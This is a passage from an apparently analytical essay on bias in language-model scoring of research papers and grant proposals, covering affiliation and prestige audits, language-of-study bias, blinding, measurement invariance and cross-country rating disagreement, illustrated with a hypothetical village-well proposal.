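The REF's scale runs from one star ("recognised nationally") to four stars ("world-leading"). These labels describe quality, not geography, but a language model may confuse the two. In *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score 1,566 articles with at least one author based in Mauritius. It scored each article in three ways: by the REF's criteria, by the same criteria with significance limited to Mauritius, and by its value to Mauritius alone.

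Limiting significance to Mauritius hardly changed the ranking. Replacing the criteria with value to Mauritius changed it almost completely, with a correlation close to zero with the ordinary quality scores. "Interviews" and "survey" were among the words typical of articles that did relatively better on value than on quality, while articles on chemical reactions and species classification did relatively worse. The low marks for surveys in the other studies may therefore depend partly on the criteria in the prompt.

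This does not show that the model judged value well. No Mauritian panel scored the articles, and the model may have responded largely to the country's name. In health and life sciences, 48 of the 50 articles that gained most from the change mentioned Mauritius, compared with one of the 50 that lost most. The value prompt also left out rigour, so a high score doesn't measure how strong the interviews were as evidence.

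Applied work on a specific subject may also lose marks under the ordinary criteria. *Journal Quality Factors from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2024) compared journals' average ChatGPT scores with national rankings. The *Journal of Natural Fibers*, whose articles include one on dyeing mulberry silk with henna leaves, had the seventh-lowest average of the 50 materials science journals. Poland's ranking gave it 140 points out of a possible 200. Thelwall and Kousha suspect that its applied and specific topics explain the low average, but its short abstracts could also be a reason, and this is only one journal.

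Human reviewers also treat some settings as general and others as local. In research on language technology, they may see a paper that tests a method only on Korean as being about Korean, though they can accept an English-only paper as being about language in general. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) defines language-of-study bias as judging a paper by the language it studies rather than its scientific merit. Experts labelled 529 review comments for this bias, and the team then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for it in 15,645 reviews, presumably written mostly by people.

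The model flagged 14.8% of reviews of papers about a single language other than English, and 0.4% of reviews of papers about English. The first figure includes undeserved praise for choosing a neglected language. The rates for negative bias alone were 10.5% and 0.35%. Among the negative comments that the experts had labelled, the most common fault (62%) was demanding that results generalise further than the paper claimed. For example, one reviewer wanted a study of Korean to add Japanese.

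Such a demand is fair if the paper claims a finding about languages in general. The experts could check the full paper for such a claim, but Gemini saw only the title, the abstract and the review. It may have made more mistakes about papers on other languages, because their reviews mention language more often, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The result still matters for automated scoring, because a developer who fine-tuned a model on such reviews would train it on the same double standard. The model could then mark down the well proposal for covering one valley, but not mark down a study for covering one American county.

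### What a benchmark accepts as a fact

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and its rules determine which evidence counts. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examines SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Each question must have one indisputable answer that does not change over time. The main source was encyclopaedic, such as Wikipedia, for 72.8% of the questions, and a community or social source for fewer than 0.1%.

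SimpleQA includes a question about when the municipality of Sonsón, in Colombia, was founded. A marker can check the official date, but the format has no place for histories of the settlement before it became a municipality. The test has 117 questions about founding dates in Colombia, which Zahra and colleagues traced to one contributor. These make up 2.7% of the test, and questions about the rest of the Global South make up another 5.4%. Counting questions by country would suggest good coverage of Colombia, although nearly all the questions about Colombia concern one kind of official record.

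Zahra and colleagues' claim that every question requires English-language archives is too strong. They gave every question the middle score on this measure, which they define as "primarily English; alternatives exist". Two raters who scored a sample agreed only moderately on this measure, and on two of the other five measures they agreed less often than chance would predict. There is also a good reason for the format, since a computer can't mark an answer without something definite to check it against.

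SimpleQA tests what models can recall and does not grade proposals, but it shows how a rule adopted for convenience can exclude a kind of evidence. The engineer's logbook could meet SimpleQA's standard if someone published it, while the families' memories of the same breakdowns could not. An evaluator that accepts only claims it can trace to a publication would make the same distinction, even if the families remembered accurately.

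### What grant reviewers missed

A funder should check whether a model detects weakened evidence before asking whether it weighs evidence fairly. Thorne and colleagues tested this by making 42 kinds of alteration to their six British proposals or the accompanying funding calls, such as removing key staff, making the methods vague or replacing the project's partners with irrelevant ones. Three language models then judged whether each AI review had criticised the planted defect. Overall, the reviews identified 21.2% of the defects.

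Detection scores, which counted a partial catch as half, averaged 0.41 for proposals that no longer fitted the altered funding call but only 0.06 for unclear writing, including vague methods and missing background. When one model read the whole proposal in a single pass, it clearly caught only 10 of 236 defects in the project's expected impact, such as irrelevant partners. Reviewing the proposal section by section raised this to 71 of 233.

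Thorne and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to fill gaps instead of flagging them. Experienced reviewers found most of the models' comments valid but too concerned with compliance. Their comments covered data protection and environmental sustainability, for instance, where human reviewers had usually just said that the ethics section was adequate. Such a model might give the well proposal credit for a "Methods" heading whether or not the logbooks support the claim.

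Scores from the single-pass reviewer also varied a lot from run to run. Only about 14% of the variance reflected differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 50% for the section-by-section reviewer. A funder that scored each version once could easily mistake this noise for a preference. All six proposals came from one computer science department. The reviewer was a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, and stronger models may do better.

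### Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) applies the two main kinds she described to algorithms.

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Quaresmini and colleagues measure the shortfall as the speaker's reliability minus the credibility the listener assigns. Suppose the families in the valley date past breakdowns correctly nine times out of ten, but an evaluator treats them as right only six times out of ten because they are villagers. The shortfall is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Evaluators do not normally report how credible they find a witness, but B's funder could test for a discount by attributing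 the same quotation to a farmer in one version and a visiting hydrologist in another. If both had seen the same breakdown and the score rose for the hydrologist, the evaluator would be discounting the farmer's word. It need not be prejudiced in the way a person is, since it could have learned the discount from biased ratings.

Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a gap in shared concepts prevents people from making sense of their own experience. Fricker's best-known example is women harassed at work before the term "sexual harassment" existed. An AI evaluator's feedback could have a similar gap. Suppose it keeps giving applicants in B the comment "insufficient evidence", using terms they had no part in defining. If nobody has a term for losing marks because of another country's conventions, an applicant may conclude that their fieldwork was poor.

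A related problem arises when people understand their situation but the evaluator's categories do not cover what they know. The families may know that a pump stayed broken for months because two households had quarrelled, while the scoring guide includes only mechanical causes. Quaresmini and colleagues list this separately as contributory injustice, a term from the philosopher Kristie Dotson.

None of this makes every low mark for testimony unjust. If the families' memories were unreliable, a low credibility rating would be accurate.

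### Telling a justified preference from a habit

Some methods support stronger conclusions than others. According to the well proposal, shared maintenance keeps wells working longer. But villages that share maintenance may also be richer or have better groundwater, and interviews in one valley cannot rule out these explanations. A trial that randomly chose which villages received help to set up shared maintenance could come much closer to ruling them out. A panel in B that cared whether the claim was true would have reason to prefer the trial, whatever its country's conventions.

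The advantage depends on the claim, however. If the proposal aimed to explain how families agree on who pays for a repair, interviews and logbooks would probably be better evidence than a statistical comparison of villages. The comparison could show how often repairs happened, but not how people reached an agreement. Similarly, a convenience sample is weak evidence of how common a problem is but can be enough to show that it exists. An evaluator with a justified preference should therefore favor different methods for different claims, rather than give the same method extra marks out of habit.

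B's funder could test for this with four versions of the proposal, pairing each of two claims with each of two kinds of evidence. Specialists from A and B would first confirm that each study was competently done and say which evidence better supports each claim. They should not rate overall merit, because those ratings could contain the same habit. These invented scores show the two possible patterns:

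| Claim | Evidence | Score if justified | Score if a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared maintenance makes wells last longer | Comparison of many villages | 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Shared maintenance makes wells last longer | Interviews and logbooks | 5 | 5 |
| How families agree on who pays | Comparison of many villages | 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| How families agree on who pays | Interviews and logbooks | 7 | 5 |

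The funder can distinguish the two patterns by subtracting the advantage of statistics for the second claim from its advantage for the first. The result is (7 − 5) − (5 − 7) = 4 in the justified pattern and (7 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 0 in the habitual one. A real evaluator could show some of both, so the funder would compare the evaluator's result with the specialists' and average many runs to reduce the noise.

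An evaluator could still pass by matching the name of a method to the type of claim, without checking how well the researchers used it. To test for this, the funder could keep the statistical comparison but cut the sample from 200 villages to six, or remove the adjustment for wealth. Either change should lower the score. The funder could also leave the interviews unchanged but replace "we asked the families" with "we conducted semi-structured interviews", provided that this was accurate. If the new phrase raised the score much more than the smaller sample lowered it, the evaluator would be rewarding technical vocabulary more than evidence.

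## How an institution's name and country change the judgement

The well proposal may also have lost marks because its cover page named a small regional college. This would be prestige bias, a change in the score caused by the standing of the named institution or author. It is easier to test for than a bias about style or method, because a researcher can replace a name without changing the rest of the text.

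### How an affiliation audit works

The method comes from research on hiring. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and counted the replies. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice, so such studies need many different résumés, which may differ in quality. By contrast, a language model that keeps no memory between requests can score the same document thousands of times, with only the author, the affiliation or the country changed.

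Howell and colleagues combined 40 invented names, four universities and ten papers, and gave each combination to GPT-4o-mini 50 times with each of five prompts. This produced 80,000 answers per prompt, plus 500 for versions with no author. That many answers can reveal very small effects, but only for those ten papers.

### Four American universities

The study paired two prestigious universities with little-known public ones in the same state: Harvard with Bridgewater State University in Massachusetts, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. This keeps geography roughly constant, so the study tests the effect of prestige rather than nationality.

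When GPT-4o-mini acted as a journal editor, a low-prestige affiliation lowered the quality score by 1.0% on average, or about 0.8 points on a score of 80 out of 100. The drop was 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. When the model acted as a specialist reviewer, the average drop was 0.6%.

The evidence on rejection is weaker. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 version of the study as evidence that papers from low-prestige affiliations are more likely to be rejected. In the study's August 2026 revision, the reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of papers from the less prestigious universities, against an average of 6.7%, and the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The effect on the editor's desk rejections was close to zero.

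Howell and colleagues also ran dozens of tests on subgroups. If no real effects existed, 65 independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 96% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁶⁵), so the team applied a stricter standard. The editor's lower quality scores met it in all three fields. The only rejection result that met it was that women fared worse relative to men at the low-prestige universities than at the prestigious ones, by 1.6 percentage points in rejection recommendations.

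All ten papers had already appeared in *PNAS*, a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on weaker papers but did not test any.

To find out what a model associates with the names, the team had a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, invent CVs for the same authors. It gave those at the low-prestige universities roughly a quarter as many citations and gave them tenure far less often, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. This shows that a model can associate a university's name with a whole career, but not that the association caused the lower scores.

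### Sixteen universities in nine countries

Vasu, who also led the rewriting experiment on hedging, worked with colleagues on a wider range of papers and institutions. They took 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected, and had nine models review each one under 16 affiliations. Eight were highly ranked, such as MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua. The other eight were the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, the University of Lagos, Midlands State University in Zimbabwe, Dong A University in Vietnam, Henan University in China, the University of Rostock in Germany and two in the United States.

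All nine models favoured the highly ranked group. GPT-4o-mini scored accepted papers higher under the stronger affiliation in 15.3% of comparisons, higher under the weaker one in 6.2%, and equally in the rest.

The design mixes prestige with country, since four of the weaker universities are in Africa or Vietnam and none of the stronger ones are. The authors' names also changed with the country. But the results for individual universities suggest that prestige mattered more. Vasu and colleagues calculated how often each university beat those in the opposite group, and in every model all eight strong universities had higher rates than all eight weak ones. With QwQ-32B, a Chinese model, Tsinghua's rate was 22% and Henan's was 9%, although both are in China. Savannah State, an American university, had the lowest rate in five of the nine models. Country may still have some effect, because Peking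 University came sixth or lower among the eight strong universities in every model but one.

Some reviews mention the affiliation. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". QwQ-32B called authors from Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". It wrote that a Savannah State affiliation "shouldn't affect the review", but then gave the paper a 7, while the same paper from Tsinghua got an 8. In a few cases it instead guessed that the paper was the authors' first submission to a top venue and gave it a higher score.

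QwQ-32B also wrote that it did not recognise Dong A as a top institution. This could be a particular problem in a new market. A panel in B might know that the regional college has the country's best hydrologists, but a model trained mostly on incumbents' documents may have no information about the college, or only that it is not famous.

A strong publication record had an even clearer effect. GPT-4o-mini scored accepted papers from the weaker universities higher in 52.4% of cases when the author had 100 papers at top venues instead of none, and never scored them lower.

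### What soft ratings show

Most of the comparisons were ties, partly because the models gave whole numbers from 1 to 10. A language model produces a number by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. In this experiment it printed the most probable rating, which Vasu and colleagues call the hard rating. They also calculated a soft rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities:

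soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

Suppose a model rates the well proposal with a famous university on the cover, and gives it a 6 with probability 0.1, a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.3. The soft rating, which is the probability-weighted average, is 7.2. With the regional college on the cover, the probabilities of 6 and 8 are swapped, and the soft rating is 6.8. The model prints 7 both times, so an audit of printed scores would find no difference.

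The team could calculate soft ratings for seven models, and the table gives results for four of them on accepted papers. The last column is calculated from the other columns and leaves out ties.

| Model | Rating | Stronger affiliation higher | Weaker affiliation higher | Tie | Stronger's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | Hard | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% | 74% |
| Ministral 8B | Soft | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% | 72% |
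| Mistral Small | Hard | 14.0% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | Soft | 65.3% | 29.8% | 4.9% | 69% |
| QwQ-32B | Hard | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B | Soft | 49.8% | 29.6% | 20.5% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hard | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Soft | 56.8% | 27.7% | 15.5% | 67% |

Vasu and colleagues suggest that training has taught the models to appear neutral while an internal preference remains. Rounding to whole numbers is a simpler explanation. When ties are excluded, the stronger affiliation's share is about the same in the whole-number and soft ratings, and in five of the seven models it is slightly lower in the soft ones. The soft ratings mostly reveal small differences that whole numbers hide, and they would do so even in a model that nobody had trained to seem fair. The percentages also show only how often one affiliation scored higher, not by how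 much. The team rounded soft ratings to two decimal places, so a lead of 0.01 counts as a win.

Such differences can still matter. A funder that averages many runs to reduce noise gets roughly the soft rating, and a funder that ranks hundreds of proposals may use the decimals to choose between them.

An affiliation can also change decisions based on hard ratings. Vasu and colleagues set a pass mark based on ICLR's acceptance rate and compared each model's decisions with and without an affiliation. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, adding a weak affiliation moved 17.5% of papers from accept to reject and 10.3% from reject to accept. Adding a strong one moved 10.3% from accept to reject and 16.7% from reject to accept. Since even a strong affiliation moved some papers to reject, much of this movement is probably due to the model's sensitivity to any change in the prompt. The effect of prestige is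 the difference between the weak and strong affiliations, about six or seven points in each direction.

### Newer models and a null result

The models in both studies are now old. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on 600 submissions to ICLR 2026. They described the author either as a less established researcher with few publications or as a well-known senior one with more than 100,000 citations. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher for the famous author. ICLR's scale goes from 0 to 10 in steps of two, so a rise of 0.5 would result if one paper in four moved up a step.

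The average gap was 0.39 points when the models saw only the abstract and still 0.32 when they saw the whole main text. The exact size is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report both 0.32 and 0.18 for what seems to be the same set-up. The contrast they tested was also extreme and named no university or country. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), an earlier study of economics papers, did name a university. Adding MIT to an anonymous paper raised the ratings given by all four models tested, by 0.11 to 0.22 points.

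*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of affiliation. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 ICLR papers with no author listed, with a highly ranked institution, or with an invented institution that sounded small. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

These figures contradict the other audits less than they seem to. Papers credited to invented institutions scored 0.7% to 0.8% lower than those credited to prestigious ones, about the same as the loss that Howell and colleagues measured with far more answers. Neither model distinguished much between papers, so there was little room for prestige bias, or the quality of the work, to show in the scores. The models' average scores for all groups of papers were between 7.0 and 8.1, while human averages ranged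 from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances.

Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, added invented CVs or the names of famous researchers to abstracts that four models scored. These additions affected the smaller models less, so larger models are not necessarily fairer. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that a model with more information about famous people may be more easily influenced by their names.

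### Names in filenames

An author's name can also reach a model by accident, for instance in a filename. Popov gave six filenames to each of four of his own unpublished texts, including an exam answer and part of a book. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each rated every combination of text and filename 152 times.

The filenames changed the scores, but not in a consistent direction. GPT and Gemini gave lower marks when the filename credited a chatbot, whereas Claude gave higher ones. Popov found no substantial penalty for an Asian name. "Document_from_Chen" scored about 0.05 points out of 10 lower than "Document_from_Sergey" with Claude and Gemini, and the same with GPT.

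The averages hide larger effects on single texts. Gemini gave the exam answer 0.24 points more under Chen's name than under Sergey's, but gave the book extract 0.35 points less. An auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that the name hardly mattered, even though it changed the marks of individual texts. Popov found a similar mix of general and text-specific effects in a second experiment with 90 texts written by language models.

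Popov asked about writing quality, not the technical errors that tools such as Refine look for. He also had to put the filename in the prompt. In a small follow-up with Claude, uploading the file instead changed both the marks and the effect of the label. An audit should therefore submit documents the same way the real system does.

### Favouring poorer countries

Models do not always favour the richer country. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives two requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV, and can grant only one. The two requesters had the same academic rank, but one came from the Global North (roughly, the richer industrialised countries) and the other from the Global South. The team tried every pairing of 32 northern and 80 southern countries, presenting each pair in both orders.

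| Model | Chose the Global South | Estimate at equal national income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large models responded mainly to poverty. If a southern country was ten times richer, the odds of the models choosing its requester were nine to ten times lower. When the two countries had equal incomes, the preference for the South mostly disappeared, and with GPT-4o it seemed to reverse. The two small models favoured the North regardless of income. They differ from the large models in training as well as size, so the study can't show which of these caused the different result.

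These preferences are easy to overstate. In a pilot, each model received one request at a time and approved them all, so the differences appeared only when the model had to refuse somebody. The prompt gave the model almost nothing except the country to base its choice on. Listing the southern requester first also multiplied the odds of choosing them by 4.5. Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality is discriminatory, but it chose by nationality in nearly all the others.

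More importantly, sharing an article is a different task from judging a proposal. Need is a sensible reason to send someone a paper they cannot afford, but not to rate their proposal higher. It can even work against an applicant: the large models often cited limited academic resources as a reason to help people in poorer countries, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite counted limited resources against the University of Lagos. B's funder therefore cannot assume that a model that readily shares articles with B's researchers would also give their proposals high scores. In the hiring audit, models slightly favoured minority names but penalised dialect, which is another reason not to generalise from one task to another.

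### How human reviewers compare

Under single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are but authors don't know who reviews them, while under double-blind review neither knows who the other is. In a randomised trial at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, the economist Rebecca Blank found that double-blind review lowered acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. Barkhordar and colleagues cite a 2017 study that similarly found that reviewers who knew the authors' identities favoured established researchers and top institutions.

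Some of the evidence on human reviewers is weaker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, compared 5,313 borderline submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2022 and found only weak evidence of a link between information about the authors and the final decision.

Zhao and colleagues also used human reviews from ICLR 2026. The conference is double-blind, but many authors post a preprint before review starts, and a reviewer can look it up. The team sorted institutions into ten tiers of reputation and gave each paper the average tier of its authors. From the lowest tier to the highest, ratings rose by about 0.64 points for papers with an early preprint and 0.45 for those without. The difference of 0.19 is an estimate of how much visible names add, and it was largest for borderline papers. Zhao and colleagues treat it as an upper limit because authors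 who post preprints tend to come from better-known institutions.

The 0.19 for human reviewers is not directly comparable with the 0.2 to 0.6 points for the language models, so the difference is not good evidence that models are more biased than people. The models read an explicit description of a star or an unknown, while human reviewers would have had to find the preprint themselves. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers, so they could not say whether their model was more or less biased than people. A fair comparison would give the same papers and names to models and human reviewers.

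### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Blinding should work better on a model than on a person, since a model without web access sees only the text it receives. Howell and colleagues recommend blinding over telling the model to be fair, which other studies have found unreliable. Blinding removes the direct effect of the name, affiliation and CV, as long as someone also removes them from filenames and page headers.

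Blinding would remove the regional college's disadvantage against Harvard, but the funder has to blind every applicant, because an anonymous proposal could lose out to ones with names. In Howell's study, a paper with any author tended to score higher than the same paper with none. By the study's estimates, a White man at a low-prestige university got an editor's score about 0.3% above the anonymous version, and one at Harvard or Stanford got about 1.3% more.

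Some authors also remain recognisable after their names are removed. Before the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers without seeing the names. The published versions were newer than its training data, but preprints and news coverage had already circulated. The model stopped recognising the papers only after the team changed their titles and abstracts. This makes blinding unequal, because a model is more likely to recognise widely discussed work from a famous laboratory than a first proposal from a regional college. A model that can search the web could also look up work it does not recognise.

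Thorough blinding also removes useful information. Alharbi deleted the acknowledgements and the whole reference list, because authors often cite themselves. Without the references, a reviewer cannot check whether the authors know the earlier research. Blinding the well proposal would remove even more, because the valley, the language of the logbooks and the families' own words all reveal the country, and little evidence would be left without them.

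The text that remains after anonymisation can affect the score even if the model never identifies the author. In the rewriting experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the models preferred confident wording even though the papers were anonymous. Barkhordar and colleagues found that reviewers treated papers about languages other than English more harshly because of their subject, regardless of who wrote them. In the job-interview study by Rao and colleagues, the Indian transcripts scored lower even after the researchers removed names and places. Human ratings at ICLR also rose with the authors' institutional tier when there was no early preprint. Better papers probably account for much of that rise, but the writing, the choice of topic or the scale of the experiments could also contribute.

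A fine-tuned scorer can favour famous universities even when their names are hidden from it. If the reviewers whose scores it was trained on knew where each proposal came from, those scores may include a bonus for famous universities. The model could learn to give that bonus to whatever tends to accompany a famous name, such as expensive equipment or a large team. To prevent this, the funder would need training scores from reviewers who had not seen the names either.

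A reasonable objection to blinding grant proposals is that a funder, unlike someone judging a finished paper, also has to decide whether the applicant can do the work, which depends partly on the institution's laboratories and staff. The funder could have the model score the idea without seeing the applicant's name or institution, then have people check whether the institution has the staff and equipment that this particular project needs. For a study of village wells, a college two hours away may be better placed than a famous university abroad.

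## Whether a score means the same thing in another market

Suppose B's funder hides every applicant's name and institution and uses A's scorer with A's pass mark of 70. The funder is assuming that a 70 stands for the same quality in B as in A. Test developers call this property measurement invariance, and they have to check for it whenever they translate a questionnaire or give the same exam in several countries.

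### Equal quality, equal scores

An evaluator has measurement invariance if equally good submissions get the same distribution of scores whatever group they come from:

P(score | quality, group) = P(score | quality).

The condition compares submissions of equal quality, so average scores can differ. If B's proposals really were worse, an invariant scorer would fail more of them.

Many psychological tests assume a straight-line relationship, score = intercept + loading × true value + noise. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to language models, uses this model to separate two forms of invariance. The strong form requires the intercept, loading and noise to be the same in every group, while metric invariance requires only equal loadings. With equal loadings, an extra point of quality adds the same amount to the score in both countries, so the scorer may rank proposals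 sensibly within each. But if the intercepts differ, a proposal needs higher quality to reach the same pass mark in one country than in the other.

Differential item functioning is the same problem in a single part of a test. An exam question has it if people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering correctly. For a proposal, the criteria in the scoring guide take the place of the questions. If equally good proposals from A and B get the same marks for originality and feasibility, but B's get lower marks for clarity, the clarity criterion functions differently for proposals from A and B.

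Analysts cannot observe ability, so they usually match people by their total score. This can find one bad criterion among good ones. But if every criterion penalises B by the same amount, the total is wrong too, and the comparison cannot detect the penalty. That could happen through a halo effect, where one strong impression raises or lowers all of a submission's marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had several language models score every essay in a set repeatedly, producing more than 100,000 scores. It is still unclear whether models show more halo than trained people. A first comparison suggested that they showed at least as much, but a second that held the scoring guide constant found no credible excess.

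### The pass mark in numbers

Suppose the scorer works like this:

score = 0.8 × quality, plus 12 if the proposal uses A's house style.

In both countries, proposal quality is normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and is independent of style. The house style is used in 90% of proposals in country A and 20% in country B.

A proposal in the house style passes if 0.8 × quality + 12 is at least 70, which means a quality of 72.5. Without the style it needs 70 / 0.8 = 87.5. About 40.1% of proposals reach the first level and 4.0% reach the second, so the pass rates are

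A: 0.9 × 0.401 + 0.1 × 0.040 = 36.5%

B: 0.2 × 0.401 + 0.8 × 0.040 = 11.2%.

B's proposals are exactly as good as A's but pass less than a third as often. The formula has no term for country, so an auditor who changed only the applicant's nationality would find no effect. Scores differ by country because the style that earns the bonus is much more common in A. The average bonus is 10.8 points in A and 2.4 in B, so a proposal of any given quality scores 8.4 points lower on average in B. In the terms above, the loading is 0.8 in both countries but the intercepts differ.

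The funder could respond by lowering its pass mark until B's pass rate matches A's, which happens at about 61.2.

| In country B | Pass mark 70 | Pass mark 61.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality needed with A's house style | 72.5 | 61.5 |
| Quality needed without it | 87.5 | 76.5 |
| Share passing with the style | 40% | 80% |
| Share passing without it | 4% | 26% |
| Share passing overall | 11% | 37% |

This closes the gap between the countries but not the one inside B. Applicants who use the local style and open with the valley still need 15 more points of quality than those who write as people do in A, so a local-style proposal of quality 76 fails while an A-style proposal of quality 62 passes. The 20% of applicants who use A's style receive 44% of the passes. To treat all applicants alike, the funder would have to remove the 12-point bonus, which it can do only if it knows that the bonus exists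 and how large it is.

### The portability trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) coined the term "portability trap" for the mistake of reusing a system built for one social setting in another without seeing how this can mislead or do harm. They trace the mistake to programmers' admiration for reusable code, which serves them well elsewhere. Machine learning encourages this habit by grouping problems by their mathematical form. Predicting who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are both classification problems, so the same tool appears to fit both.

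The trap can also occur between more similar settings. Selbst and colleagues say that even two court districts may have different enough concerns about fairness that a system should not move between them. They also think that adapting the model statistically is not enough, because such methods treat a new setting as a change in how features and labels are distributed. In the example, these methods could adjust for the house style's drop from 90% of proposals to 20%, and with ratings from B they could be used to fit the model to what B's panels prefer. But they do not represent the process around the score, such as whether an applicant can appeal or whether reviewers defer to the machine. Selbst and colleagues' example is American judges, who follow risk scores inconsistently, so a guarantee that the scores are fair does not guarantee fair decisions.

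Methods for checking fairness can also fail to carry over to a new country. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised communities in India, and reviewed how Indian institutions were using algorithms. They found that Western methods depend on conditions that often do not hold there. Most fairness research looks at race and gender, the main categories in American debate, and gives little attention to caste. Datasets fit people with a large digital record, typically middle-class men, and miss the half of the population that was then offline. Western methods also rely on journalists, public-records laws and fairly responsive companies to help expose bad systems and get them changed, as they do in the United States.

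Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that running a Western fairness test on Indian groups can be "window dressing" if nothing else changes. Their interviews, from about 2020, identify problems but don't measure how common they are. The argument still applies to a vendor's certificate. B's funder would learn nothing about its own language groups, or about proposals that open with a valley, from proof that a scorer treats men and women equally in A.

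### Why nobody can simply check

In the example, quality is a known number, but a real funder sees only scores, pass rates and other people's ratings, each of which can mislead.

Unequal pass rates can reflect a difference in quality rather than a fault in the scorer. Suppose the scorer gave every proposal the 12 points regardless of style. B's pass rate would still be 11% if its proposals had an average quality of 60 instead of 70. A scorer can also be at fault even when its scores correlate highly with quality. In B, differences in quality contribute 64 to the variance of the scores and differences in style contribute 23, so the correlation between score and quality is √(64/87) = 0.86. In A it is 0.91. Both would look excellent in a validation report, because a correlation measures how well the scores order proposals and is unaffected by a shift that applies to a whole group.

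The remaining option is to compare the scores with human ratings, but the result depends on who did the rating, and the raters may share the scorer's norm. If A's panels also gave 12 points for the house style, the scorer would match their ratings perfectly and appear invariant. If panels in B preferred the local style, the scorer would look even more biased compared with their ratings than compared with true quality.

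### Disagreement between countries and within them

It is hard to measure how far raters in different countries disagree. In October 2026, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji reported an attempt in *CuBEs* that covered 12 countries, from Uganda to Germany, with five annotators in each. The annotators read short examples of AI behaviour and labelled each as showing, partially showing or not showing a fault such as political bias. The examples addressed 11 underlying questions, such as whether presenting both sides of an issue always makes an answer balanced. The majority chose the same label in all 12 countries on only one of the 11 questions. Majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for example, were stricter than the rest when an answer invoked a stereotype.

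The finding compares national majorities, and a majority among five people can easily arise by chance. Suppose 60% of people in every country would answer yes to a question. Five people drawn at random would have a "yes" majority 68% of the time, so all 12 countries would have one only 0.68¹² = 1% of the time. With 15 independent answers per country, the figure would still be about 6%. Actual agreement within countries was low, averaging 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also adapted the examples to local life in each country, so some of the differences may come from the texts.

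Ayad and colleagues found that LLM judges' verdicts varied less between countries than people's did. Majorities of five people vary by chance, which would account for some of that difference. The study is good evidence that no single set of labels is safe as a universal standard for these questions, but weak evidence about what people in any one country think.

To show that two groups hold different standards, a researcher needs high agreement inside each group and low agreement between them. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to showing this. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture on a five-point scale, answering questions of taste or plausibility. Agreement was 0.86 inside the American group and 0.74 inside the Chinese one. The correlation between the groups' average ratings was −0.12. Both groups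 recognised which culture each image came from, so they disagreed about its merits. For example, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in China see it as a fresh, reliable meal.

The researchers picked many of the items expecting them to divide the two groups, so the figure does not measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. It does show that raters can disagree for valid reasons, not just through carelessness. Averaging the two groups' ratings would hide such disagreement, as pooling preference data does.

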